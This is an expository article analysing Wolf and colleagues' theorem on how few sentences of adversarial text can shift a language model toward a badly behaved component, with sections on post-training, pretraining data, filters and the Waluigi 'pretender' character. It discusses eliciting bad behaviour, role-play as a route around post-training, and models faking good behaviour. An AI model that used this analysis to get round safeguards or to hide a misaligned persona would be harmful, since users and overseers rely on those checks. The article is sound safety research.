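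$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\big[D\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big] > \beta$$

For the careless author, this average was about 0.15 per sentence. The 2023 version required the gap to persist after every possible text. The 2024 version requires it only on average, and only after text that the bad component would generate. The main proof uses only this weaker condition.

The bad component's expected score must also stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Otherwise, a prompt could put nearly all the weight on the bad component and that component could still behave well in that context. This condition is demanding. The malicious author in the earlier example gave harmful answers to half of all unrelated questions, so if harmful answers score −1 and the rest +1, that author's average score is zero, which is too high to meet the condition.

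### Why a few sentences are enough

Suppose the bad component writes a text of m sentences. Each sentence adds more than β to its log odds on average, so the whole text adds more than mβ on average. An average cannot exceed every value that went into it, so at least one text of m sentences must add more than mβ. After that text, the weight w left on the well-behaved component is small:

$$w \;\le\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, e^{-m\beta}$$

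The model's expected score is now a weighted average of the two components' scores, with weight w on the good one. Scores can differ by 2 at most, so the model's score is within 2w of the bad component's. Let ε be the permitted gap between the two. Solving for the number of sentences gives the theorem's bound:

$$m = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4}{\beta}$$

Some text of this length brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. (The published proof has a little slack, and ln 2 would do in place of ln 4.)

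Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama 2 models that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10, or 2.6 sentences. The bad component here starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. Making it another 485 million times rarer would raise ln(1/α) to 40 and the bound to 4.6 sentences.

The table gives the bound in sentences for ε = 0.01. Its last row lies outside the estimated range.

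| ln(1/α) | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Making a behaviour rarer raises the bound so little because each sentence multiplies the odds. When β is 10, an average sentence from the bad component multiplies the odds of that component by about 22,000, so cutting α by a factor of 22,000 adds only one sentence to the bound. Raising the bound to 100 sentences this way would require an α of around 10⁻⁴³². Halving β, by contrast, doubles the bound. If the components were as hard to tell apart as the careful and careless authors, the bound for ln(1/α) = 20 would be 173 sentences.

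The argument still works if later sentences carry less evidence, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, provided the total evidence grows without limit. However, the required prompt length then increases faster as the behaviour becomes rarer.

The bound gives a prompt length that is sufficient, but a much shorter prompt may also work, because someone choosing the sentences can look for ones that provide far more evidence than average. A higher bound therefore doesn't prove that a model is safer. Wolf and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could limit the length of interactions as a safeguard, but this only works if there is also a minimum length below which no prompt succeeds. The 2023 version of the theorem makes an extra assumption that no sentence provides more evidence than c. This implies a minimum, since reaching even odds then takes at least ln((1 − α)/α)/c sentences.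 The 2024 version replaces the cap with a limit on the variance of the evidence, σ² per sentence, which allows rare sentences with very strong evidence.

A further theorem covers text that the bad component generates without any selection, since a proof that one such text exists might not matter much if nobody would ever come across it. Unselected text brings out the behaviour with probability at least 1 − δ if it is longer than both 2m and 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences. In the example, a 90% chance requires about 5 sentences if σ/β is 0.35 and 40 if it is 1, the two ends of the estimated range.

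All of this text has to come from the bad component or resemble what it would write. Length alone has no effect in this theory. A long conversation made of text that the well-behaved component is more likely to write lowers the log odds of the bad behaviour, so the theorem doesn't predict that an assistant will deteriorate over an ordinary working day.

### Protective openings, conversations and repeated sampling

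Developers usually put instructions at the start of a model's context to encourage good behaviour. In log odds, these instructions are evidence for the well-behaved component, and later text has to outweigh them. Let the opening have |s₀| sentences typical of the well-behaved component, and let β′ be an upper limit on the average evidence that such a sentence gives for that component. Under somewhat stronger conditions than before, Wolf and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, this length is enough:

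$$m + \frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s_0| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s_0|}{\delta}} + 1$$

Each protective sentence lowers the log odds by up to β′ on average, and each bad sentence raises them by at least β, so cancelling one protective sentence may take β′/β bad ones. The square root allows for an opening with unusually strong evidence. The final 1 counts an initial badly behaved sentence, because the stronger version of distinguishability only has to hold after such a sentence.

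With β′/β = 2, σ/β = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, an opening of ten sentences raises the bound in the example from 2.6 sentences to about 27, and an opening of twenty raises it to about 49. Making the bad component 485 million times rarer added only two sentences to the bound. But these are upper bounds, and real instructions may provide much less evidence than β′ allows.

In a conversation, the model's own replies have a similar effect. While the well-behaved component holds most of the weight, most replies come from it, and each one then counts as evidence for it. A refusal, for example, makes further refusals more likely. If the model gives k replies with lengths |a₁| to |aₖ|, the total amount of user text that is enough becomes

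$$m + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|a_i| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{k\,|a_i|}{\delta}}\right) + k$$

With the same numbers, the guarantee requires about 72 sentences if the model gives five replies of four sentences each, compared with 2.6 sentences in a single message.

The same mechanism works in reverse once the bad component holds most of the weight, because its replies then become further evidence for it. Wolf and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the expected score of a model in this state would stay below γ/2 until the later conversation was comparable in length to the text that changed the model. Both results treat the model's replies as evidence like any other text, which is the kind of updating Ortega and colleagues warned against in their game with the prize and the frog.

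A developer can also have the model write n replies and show the user only the best. Wolf and colleagues assume a perfect judge, who always picks the reply with the highest score. A bad reply gets through only if all n come from the bad component, so its probability is that component's posterior raised to the power n. With ten replies and a posterior of 90%, the user sees a bad reply 35% of the time. With a posterior of 99.9%, the user sees one 99% of the time. To make a bad reply as likely as it would be without selection, the prompt has to make the weight on the good component about n times smaller, which takes an extra ln n of evidence. The bound on prompt length therefore grows by only (ln n)/β sentences. When β is 10, choosing among 100 replies adds less than half a sentence, and choosing among a million adds 1.4.

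These theorems apply to a model with fixed weights whose behaviour outsiders can change only through text. They don't cover activation steering, which changes the computation itself. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) derives conditions under which steering can guarantee good behaviour, though it makes the model less helpful. The improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the vector added to the activations, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that size, so a small vector gives the best trade-off. If steering acts like a change of prior, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, enough further text would overcome a vector of fixed size, so the guarantee probably requires a vector large enough to outweigh the text in the context.

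### Rare personas and the effect of post-training

The 2023 version has a different fourth theorem in place of the one on choosing among replies. That theorem divides the model into many personas instead of two components. A text has to favour one persona over all the others at once, so the theorem requires a stronger form of distinguishability, and the required length also depends on the logarithm of the number of personas.

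A rare but distinctive persona can therefore be easier to bring out than a more common but vaguer tendency. In the two-component formula, a persona with ln(1/α) = 30 and β = 20 has a bound of 1.8 sentences. A general tendency with ln(1/α) = 18 and β = 5 has a bound of 4.8 sentences, although it starts out about 160,000 times more probable. Wolf and colleagues expect this to happen with characters that a model learned especially well in pretraining. They offer this to explain why asking a model to play a character had been an effective way around its post-training.

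They also conjecture that post-training lowers α but raises β. Training that makes desired sentences more likely and undesired ones less likely should also make the model better at telling them apart. A sentence that was about equally likely under both components before training may become much more likely under one of them, and so provide more evidence. If post-training raised ln(1/α) from 5 to 20 and β from 2 to 10, to use invented numbers, the bound would fall from 5.5 sentences to 2.6. Less text would then be enough to change the model's behaviour, even though it behaves better with no context.

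The evidence for this comes from Wolf and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 13B before and after post-training. On both behaviours they tested, the fitted β for the pretrained model was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. The pretrained model began to give bad replies after a single sentence of bad text and then changed smoothly. The chat model still gave only good replies at that point, and its later change was less smooth. A lower α and a higher β in the chat model would produce this difference. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the pretrained model's replies were usually either bad or irrelevant, so it had little good behaviour to lose. Wolf and colleagues leave the claim as a conjecture.

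Arora and colleagues' fits to Llama 3.1 8B support the claim that post-training lowers α. They are inconclusive about whether β rises, because the fitted efficiency went up for one kind of behaviour and down for the others.

### The Llama 2 experiment

Nobody knows how to extract the components of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, each on statements expressing one bad behaviour, either disagreeableness or hostility to immigration. In a check on earlier Llama models, they fine-tuned two copies for each of 100 behaviours, one on good statements and one on bad ones. Comparing the probabilities that the two copies gave to a statement typically classified it correctly as good or bad more than 95% of the time.

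The estimate of β used the unmodified chat model as the well-behaved component and a fine-tuned copy as the bad one. The copy wrote texts of various lengths, then generated 64 eight-token continuations of each. The evidence was how much more probable these continuations were under the copy than under the chat model. For disagreeableness, the average evidence stayed above about 20, which gives β ≈ 20. The same data gave β′ ≈ 30 and σ² ≈ 50. For hostility to immigration, β was about half as large. When the text began with a neutral passage, the evidence was weaker at first, but it returned to about 20 after one badly behaved sentence.

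Twenty units of evidence from eight tokens means that each token is about 12 times as likely under one model as under the other. Any difference between the models contributes to this figure, including vocabulary, format or sentence length. A fine-tuned copy that differed only in its clipped style would also look highly distinguishable.

The chat model continued to behave well after reading this copy's texts. Wolf and colleagues needed it to, because they were using the chat model to stand in for the well-behaved component. But its good behaviour also means that the copy can't be a component of the chat model with a weight in the estimated range. Even at ln(1/α) = 30, evidence of 20 per sentence would have given the copy most of the weight within two sentences.

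To test the changeover, they used a differently trained copy whose texts did alter the chat model's behaviour. They measured how far the chat model's predictions were from the copy's as both read more of the copy's text. If the copy were a true component, this distance should obey

$$D\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s)\big) \;<\; \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,\ln(1/\alpha) - \beta m}\big)$$

where m is the number of sentences read. With no context, the distance should be about ln(1/α), because the model gives the bad component's typical sentences only α times the probability that the component itself gives them. Each sentence should then reduce the distance by about β until it is close to zero. The starting height and the slope of the curve therefore give estimates of α and β.

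For disagreeableness, a straight line fitted to the first three sentences gave ln(1/α)/β = 3, which predicts a changeover at about three sentences. Given the estimated range for ln(1/α), this ratio also implies that β is at most 10, half the value from the other copy. Estimates of β evidently depend a good deal on how researchers train the stand-in.

Wolf and colleagues then took ten of the copy's texts, collected 32 replies from the chat model after each sentence, and labelled each reply by hand as good or bad based on its first sentence. The share of good replies fell when the text reached about the predicted length. A protective opening delayed the fall by about one sentence.

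The experiment shows that text from a badly behaved copy could change a 2023 chat model's behaviour within a few sentences, and that the chat model's predictions moved towards the copy's as this happened. It doesn't show that the chat model contained the copy as a component, because a model that only imitated the style of the preceding text would also converge on the copy. The two measurements also aren't independent, because a model whose predictions approach the copy's will usually give worse replies too. The match between the predicted and observed changeover is therefore weaker support for the theory than it first appears.

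Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the copy isn't a true component and that their α and β are approximations, but they argue that components correspond to parts of the training data. If the pretraining text included material similar to the fine-tuning statements, a copy tuned on those statements should resemble the component that this material produced. This is plausible for common attitudes such as disagreeableness, but it is little evidence of the component's weight after post-training.

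The estimates also don't transfer easily to newer models. At the low end of the Llama 2 range, with β = 5 and each example counted as one sentence, eight examples would add 40 to the log odds, enough to overcome any prior weight in the estimated range. Yet in Liu and colleagues' tests, eight examples of reckless financial advice drew no misaligned replies from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. If the theorem's components describe these models at all, at least one of the estimates, for β or for the prior weight, must be wrong for them.

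## What the theorem assumes, and whether models satisfy it

The theorem assumes that the behaviour belongs to a component, that training leaves that component some weight, and that evidence for it keeps arriving. A nonzero probability of the behaviour is not enough. The result matters in practice only if somebody also writes the text that supplies the evidence.

### A rare behaviour that no prompt makes common

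Suppose each sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being an insult, whatever the context. Any particular insult has a positive probability, and so does a whole page of insults. But even if a user fills the context with insults, the model still produces one only once in a million sentences on average.

The theorem can apply only if this model has a badly behaved component. Let q be the chance of an insult, and consider texts of L sentences. Suppose a component insults with probability at least p after every context, where p has to exceed one half for its average score to be negative. The component writes an all-insult text with probability at least pᴸ, while the whole model does so with probability qᴸ. The component's share of the model therefore satisfies

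$$\alpha \le \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{L}$$

This shrinks to zero as L grows. Over unlimited text no such component has positive weight, and the theorem doesn't apply.

A real model has a finite window, so the weight of an always-insulting component can be as large as qᴸ, which is tiny but positive. The theorem then does apply. Each insult favours this component by about ln(1/q), or 13.8, because the rest of the model insults at almost exactly the rate q. The bound becomes

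$$m \approx \frac{L \ln\frac{1}{q} + \ln\frac{4}{\epsilon}}{\ln\frac{1}{q}} = L + \frac{\ln(4/\epsilon)}{\ln(1/q)}$$

| Window (sentences) | Largest weight of an always-insulting component | Bound for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10.4 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 100.4 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000.4 |

The theorem is still true of this model, but it has no practical use because the prompt it guarantees is always slightly longer than the context window.

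In a second model, one text in a million comes from an author who insults in every sentence, and the other authors never insult. Both models open fresh chats with an insult equally often, but after a single insult in the context, the second model insults in every later sentence. A test of opening sentences alone therefore can't distinguish the probability of a behaviour from the weight of a component.

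One could reply that no real language model resembles the first of these, since context changes the behaviour of real models a great deal. Wolf and colleagues chose a mixture over whole texts to capture this. In their appendix on limitations, they argue that any division of the training sources into two groups gives two components, one of which usually scores lower than the other. This is right, but the theorem also requires the lower-scoring component to stay bad after every prompt. For example, the members of a forum might insult each other in arguments but write kindly when somebody dies. The forum may be a bad source on average, but a message of condolence in the context would make it polite.

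A milder condition would be enough, because the proof uses the component's bad behaviour only after the prompt that the proof constructs. If the variance of the evidence is also limited, the component only needs to keep behaving badly after most text that it generates itself. A component that imitates an argumentative forum could meet this condition.

Wolf and colleagues also looked for components inside LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the models' activations separated statements of good and bad behaviour with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. The models therefore represent the difference between the two kinds of statement, but a model with a constant rate of insults could do so too. The appendix then splits the activations into a bad part and a remainder, and derives two components from the formula that turns the network's scores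 into probabilities. This derivation covers a single next-token prediction, whereas the theorem requires a mixture over whole texts. It also gives the bad component a share proportional to eᵘ − 1 for each token, where u is the token's score from the bad part of the activations. That share is negative whenever u is negative, so the result isn't always a probability distribution.

### Reweighting without exclusion

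Suppose that the pretrained model does contain a bad component. Whether post-training can remove it depends on the method. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the answer follows from the formula of Korbak and colleagues for the best possible result. In the same notation as before, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

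Their formula, written out with the constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one, is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible outcome of training. For any finite reward the exponential factor is positive, so every text the original model could produce remains possible. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole trajectories, the sequences of an agent's actions and observations.

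Other objectives do exclude texts. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, so the model repeats itself. A hard rule can also exclude texts, for instance by giving zero probability to any text containing a curse and rescaling the rest. But Korbak and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent the resulting distribution exactly.

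The effect of reweighting on a component depends on what the reward scores. If the reward scores each text once, as a whole, reweighting multiplies the component's odds by a fixed factor. Suppose texts from the bad component earn one unit of reward less than the others. With λ = 0.1, the component becomes about 22,000 times rarer, which adds 10 to ln(1/α) and, at β = 10, one sentence to the theorem's bound. With λ = 0.001, a value Anthropic has used, the same gap adds 1,000 to ln(1/α) and 100 sentences to the bound. A component's weight can therefore be positive but far too small to matter within a prompt of ordinary length.

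Developers usually score each reply given its prompt, however. If this kind of training reached its optimum everywhere, it would lower the log odds of a bad reply by the same amount after every prompt. Suppose that even after endless bad text the original model gives bad replies at most 99.9% of the time, because the bad authors occasionally behave. The log odds of a bad reply then can't exceed about 6.9. If training subtracts 10, they can't exceed about −3.1, and the trained model gives bad replies at most about 4% of the time, however long the prompt. The posterior of the original component can approach certainty, but the chance of a bad reply can't rise above that component's own rate. The theorem's conclusion could therefore fail even though every reply stays possible.

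Real training doesn't reach the optimum π*, especially on prompts unlike those used in training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian result describes training as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early at a chosen distance from the original model. Reinforcement learning also relies on sampled replies. A component with a weight of one in a billion would probably never appear in a million samples, so training would do little to make it rarer. This is a better argument than the formula for π* that bad components survive.

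The penalty itself gives rare components very little protection. If the two components never write the same texts, dropping the bad one entirely moves the model a distance of

$$D(P_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \approx \alpha$$

For a component with a weight of 0.001, the penalty is λ times 0.001. The distance in the opposite direction, D(π₀ ‖ P₊), is infinite, because the original model produces texts that the new one never would. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest gain in reward available at a fixed distance from the original model. At the optimum, the gain equals λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the distances in both directions, so a finite gain implies that training has excluded nothing. A run that stops short of the optimum does not guarantee this, and could leave a component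 with more or less weight than the formula predicts.

### Changing the pretraining data

Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the text from which the components come. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained without documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

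The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. Some scenarios came from articles and matched the situations in the synthetic documents. The others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
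|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Combining the two did about as well as adding good examples alone. Even with text about AI removed, a model can presumably learn about deception and the pursuit of power from text about people.

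The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. If each document simply added weight to a character, and post-training then shifted every model by the same amount, it should have done worse.

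Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" for a rate of behaviour, not the weight of a component. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% isn't a strong inclination towards misconduct. The fall from 45% to 9% lowers the log odds by 2.1. If that were a change in a component's weight, a single sentence would more than cancel it at the values of β estimated for Llama 2. All the scenarios were single questions, so nobody knows how much contrary text it would take to undo the improvement. The bad characters also seem to have remained available, since training on text about aligned AI didn't protect models against emergent misalignment when they were later fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data.

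Removing training data works better when a behaviour depends on facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the pretraining data for models of the same size. The filtered models scored far lower on questions about the subject, and their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. But when the context included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as unfiltered ones.

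This last result lies outside the theorem, in which context only selects among components that the model already has. Context can also supply information that no component had, so a model can still use facts that were filtered out of its training data if they appear in its context.

Behavioural tests would have trouble confirming that a developer had removed a component. A million clean replies in fresh chats show, with 95% confidence, that bad replies occur less than about three times in a million. For a component that always behaves badly, ln(1/α) is then at least 12.7. At β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound could still be as low as 1.9 sentences. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that, for a model whose behaviour depends on clues that it is being tested, no finite set of tests can decide between two hypotheses that agree on every tested conversation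 and differ elsewhere.

### When the evidence runs out

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax the requirement that each further sentence of bad text add at least β of evidence on average. They let the evidence from a sentence fall as β/nᵈ, where n is the length of the text so far and 0 ≤ d < 1. (They write η for this exponent, which plays the same role as the discount exponent of Bigelow and colleagues.) The total evidence still grows without limit, so the theorem's conclusion still holds for a long enough text.

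The guarantee can require a very long context. If ln(1/α) is 20, ε is 0.01 and the first sentence adds 1 to the log odds, the guarantee requires a total of 26.

| Evidence from the nth sentence | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 1/√n | 188 |
| 1/n | about 110 billion |
| 1/n² | no length is enough |

If the evidence from the nth sentence falls as 1/n, just outside the range in the appendix, the total still grows without limit, but only as the logarithm of n. If the evidence falls as any steeper power of n, the total is bounded. For 1/n², it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the evidence from the first sentence.

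Without enough average evidence, the proof fails, but a carefully chosen text might still succeed. Safety requires a limit on every text. Suppose that no text can favour the bad component by more than E in total. Then Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{text})} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{E}$$

With E = 16.4 and ln(1/α) = 20, the posterior of the bad component cannot exceed 2.8%. Under this condition, making a component rarer gives lasting protection, which the theorem rules out for constant β.

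The total evidence could be finite if the components differ only in how a text begins, or if both copy whatever came before. After a page of insults, even a polite author continuing the page would expect another insult, so the next one is little evidence of who is writing. There may be such a limit in Li and colleagues' coin experiments, where flips after the first 32 added little in Llama-3.1-8B. But the existing curves are too short to show whether the total is finite. Evidence per example that falls as n⁻⁰·⁹ would be hard to tell apart from evidence that falls as n⁻¹·¹ over 128 examples, the most that Bigelow and colleagues used, although only the first has an unlimited total.

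The same arithmetic reveals a problem in the Llama 2 experiment. A model gives every text at least α times the probability that a component with weight α gives it, so the evidence for that component over the whole model can never total more than ln(1/α). Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) from the initial distance between the chat model and a badly behaved copy, and their fitted line falls from that value to zero over three sentences. The distances before the first, second and third sentences are 1, 2/3 and 1/3 of the starting value, which add up to twice that value. If the copy really were a component, ln(1/α) would therefore have to be at least double the estimate.

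### Existence, search and ordinary use

The proof of the main theorem uses an averaging argument to show that a suitable text exists. The chance that someone writes such a text depends on the writer.

Suppose first that a context is a random text from the model's own distribution, with good and bad authors in the proportions the model has learned. The posterior probability of the bad component is then a martingale, so its average stays at α as the text grows. The chance that it ever reaches a level w is therefore at most α/w, however long the text becomes. With ln(1/α) = 20, the chance that it ever reaches 50% is at most about four in a billion. The theorem holds for this model, but almost nobody who used it in this way would see the behaviour.

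Real users don't draw their messages from the model's distribution. Without anyone intending it, hours of failed tests and angry complaints may resemble a bad component's output more than typical training text does. The martingale bound doesn't cover such sessions, and the theorem doesn't establish how common they are.

An adversary chooses the text deliberately. The proof builds its prompt by sampling from the model's true bad component, and Wolf and colleagues concede in the limitations appendix that nobody can do this. They answer that any text will do if it is sufficiently more probable under the bad component than under the good one, and that text from their fine-tuned copy was enough to change Llama 2's behaviour. This is a fair reply for a 2023 model. For a newer one, the theorem shows only that such text may exist, not that a search would find it in a reasonable time.

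The theorem also describes a frozen model on its own, whereas a deployed model usually has filters around it. The version in which a judge picks the best of n replies comes closest, but it requires the system to show one of them. A perfect judge that could withhold all n would block every bad reply, whatever the prompt. With an imperfect judge, the outcome depends on which bad replies it misses, which the theorem does not estimate. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses a filtered system of this kind, in which post-training leaves every text possible and the prompt and output filters have limited computing power.

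A system can also rewrite a user's message before the model reads it, which limits how much evidence gets through. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) calculates what this costs the user. If there are K equally likely tasks and the rewritten prompt carries at most B units of information about which one the user wants (in natural-log units), the chance of serving the wrong task is at least

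$$1 - \frac{B + \ln 2}{\ln K}$$

With 1,000 possible tasks and B = 3, the system gets the task wrong at least 46% of the time. A channel narrow enough to block an adversary's evidence would also block much of what an honest user needs to say.

Limiting context length has a similar drawback. Wolf and colleagues write their proofs for texts of any length and note that one can substitute a finite window. By their estimates for Llama 2, the prompt the theorem guarantees is only a few sentences long, so a window short enough to exclude it would be useless for most work. For a model closer to the constant-rate example, even the longest window would be too short to hold that prompt.

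## When the model's own words become its evidence

As a conversation grows, more and more of its text is the model's own. Those replies may count as evidence about who is speaking, as they do in Wolf and colleagues' result on conversations. Even then, if the model follows Bayes' rule, the feedback doesn't make every long conversation end strangely. The model's belief can move a long way in a single conversation, but its average over many conversations stays where it started.

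### Why average belief stays constant

Let w be the current posterior of a bad component P₋, with the rest of the weight on a good component P₊. The model then gives the next sentence s the probability

$$P(s) = w\,P_-(s) + (1-w)\,P_+(s)$$

where every term depends on the text so far. After reading s, the model's posterior for the bad component is wP₋(s)/P(s). If the model also wrote s, it drew the sentence with probability P(s), so the expected new posterior is

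$$\sum_s P(s)\,\frac{w\,P_-(s)}{P(s)} = w\sum_s P_-(s) = w$$

This equality is the martingale property.

Suppose the careful author makes errors in 10% of sentences, the careless author makes them in 30%, and the careless author currently has a weight of 20%. The model's next sentence then has a 14% chance of containing an error. An error would raise the careless author's weight to 42.9%, and a clean sentence would lower it to 16.3%. The average of these two new weights, counting each by its probability, is still exactly 20%.

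The model's belief still changes within each run. If it keeps writing, the careless author's weight eventually approaches either zero or one, and it approaches one in 20% of runs. Errors become more common in those runs because the model gradually settles on the careless author, though someone who read only one of them might suspect a self-reinforcing fault. The prior determines how often the model settles on each author, and the average error rate over all runs stays at 14% from the first sentence to the thousandth.

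The property is a weak safeguard. In Ortega and colleagues' game with the prize and the frog, the deluded model always becomes certain, without justification, of whichever box it picks. But it picks each box half of the time, so its average belief that the prize is in box 1 stays at the correct value of one half.

If a user writes the sentences instead, drawing them from a distribution q, the expected posterior is

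$$w \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{P_-(s)}{P(s)}$$

which generally differs from w unless q is the distribution that the model expected. For example, a user who makes errors in 30% of sentences raises the careless author's weight from 20% to 24.3% on average with a single sentence. Belief can therefore drift in a predictable direction during a chat although the model makes no mistake in its inference. Changing how the software draws tokens has a similar effect. If it always chose the likeliest kind of sentence, here a clean one, the careless author's weight could only fall.

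The average error rate stays constant only because each author has constant habits. If a character's behaviour changes partway through the text, average behaviour can change too, even though the average belief about the character stays the same.

### The hidden character

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argues that a chatbot's good behaviour is unstable because a bad character may be faking it. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. The essay claims that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out, for three reasons: rules tend to appear where people break them, a description of a character need only be negated to describe its opposite, and stories pair heroes with villains.

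Nardo also concluded in the essay that a long enough conversation must end with the bad character in control, a claim that *thoughts on the waluigi effect* calls the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". A polite reply might come from a sincerely polite character or from a rude one who is pretending. The pretender might stop pretending at any point, and one rude outburst would rule out the sincere character. But no polite reply can rule out the pretender, because pretenders write polite replies too. Nardo's evidence was conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude and didn't become polite again.

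The asymmetry is real. Suppose the pretender has a prior weight of 1% and reveals itself with probability 1% per turn, while the sincere character is never rude. An outburst is then conclusive evidence for the pretender, but a polite turn favours the sincere character by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The conclusion still doesn't follow. Only 1% of conversations have a pretender in them to begin with, so the share that has turned after n turns is

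$$0.01\,(1 - 0.99^n)$$

| Turns | Conversations that have turned | Pretender's weight in the others | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.91% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.37% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.99% | 0.007% | 1% |

The share of conversations that have turned never exceeds 1%. In the others, each polite reply makes the pretender a little less likely, and this decrease exactly balances the rise to certainty in the conversations that have turned.

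Visible behaviour still gets worse as conversations get longer. A developer who tested single replies would find an outburst in one conversation out of 10,000, while users who talked for 100 turns would find one in 63 out of 10,000. Bad behaviour can therefore become more common with length even when inference is correct and average belief stays constant. But if inference is correct, the share of conversations with an outburst can't rise above the pretender's prior weight.

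Commenters on the essay made the same objection. One reader imagined a sincere character who always writes "A" and a pretender who writes "A" or "B" with equal probability. If both are equally likely at the start, half of all conversations never contain a "B", no matter how long they run. Nardo replied that this was probably right.

For every conversation to turn, the model would need some further property, such as giving no weight to a character who stays good forever, so that even the sincere ones turn eventually. Several commenters pointed out another possibility: a model with a limited context window loses old evidence, which stops the pretender's weight from falling to zero. In the example above, a model with a 100-turn window never puts the pretender below 0.37%. If a pretender stays rude once revealed, half of all conversations would turn within about 19,000 turns. With a 1,000-turn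 window, that would take about 160 million turns. Losing old evidence could therefore make the turn inevitable in theory but still unlikely in any conversation people actually have.

The model might also add up evidence badly. One commenter expected most imperfect predictors to handle one large update better than many small ones. If a model recognised an outburst but ignored the slight evidence in each polite turn, the pretender's weight would stay at 1% until an outburst, and half of all conversations would have one within about 6,900 turns, however much the model could remember. This is the most plausible way to rescue the conjecture, because experiments have found that models answering directly give old evidence too little weight.

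Nardo accepted the point about memory and also withdrew the claim that the turn is inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word. The Bing conversations don't settle the matter. One commenter recalled that the chatbot had turned sooner than a limited memory would explain, and another suspected that people had shared only the most striking cases.

Nardo also suggested in the discussion that training would have removed any character that reveals itself at random, leaving only pretenders that wait for a particular phrase. A user would usually supply that phrase, so the martingale property would no longer limit how many conversations turn. The model's own replies would matter much less than what users write.

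### Testing the property with coin flips

Testing whether real models keep their average belief constant requires some care. Any program that writes text token by token defines a probability for every possible text. For example, its forecast that a conversation will shift by turn 100 automatically equals the average of its forecasts one turn later. A model can therefore fail only a test that compares forecasts about different parts of the text that ought to agree.

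Coin flips provide such a case, because their order doesn't matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state the requirement as

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

for every k, where Z₁ to Zₙ are the flips that the model has seen. After 50 flips, the model should expect heads equally often on flip 51 and flip 150, even if it makes up the flips in between.

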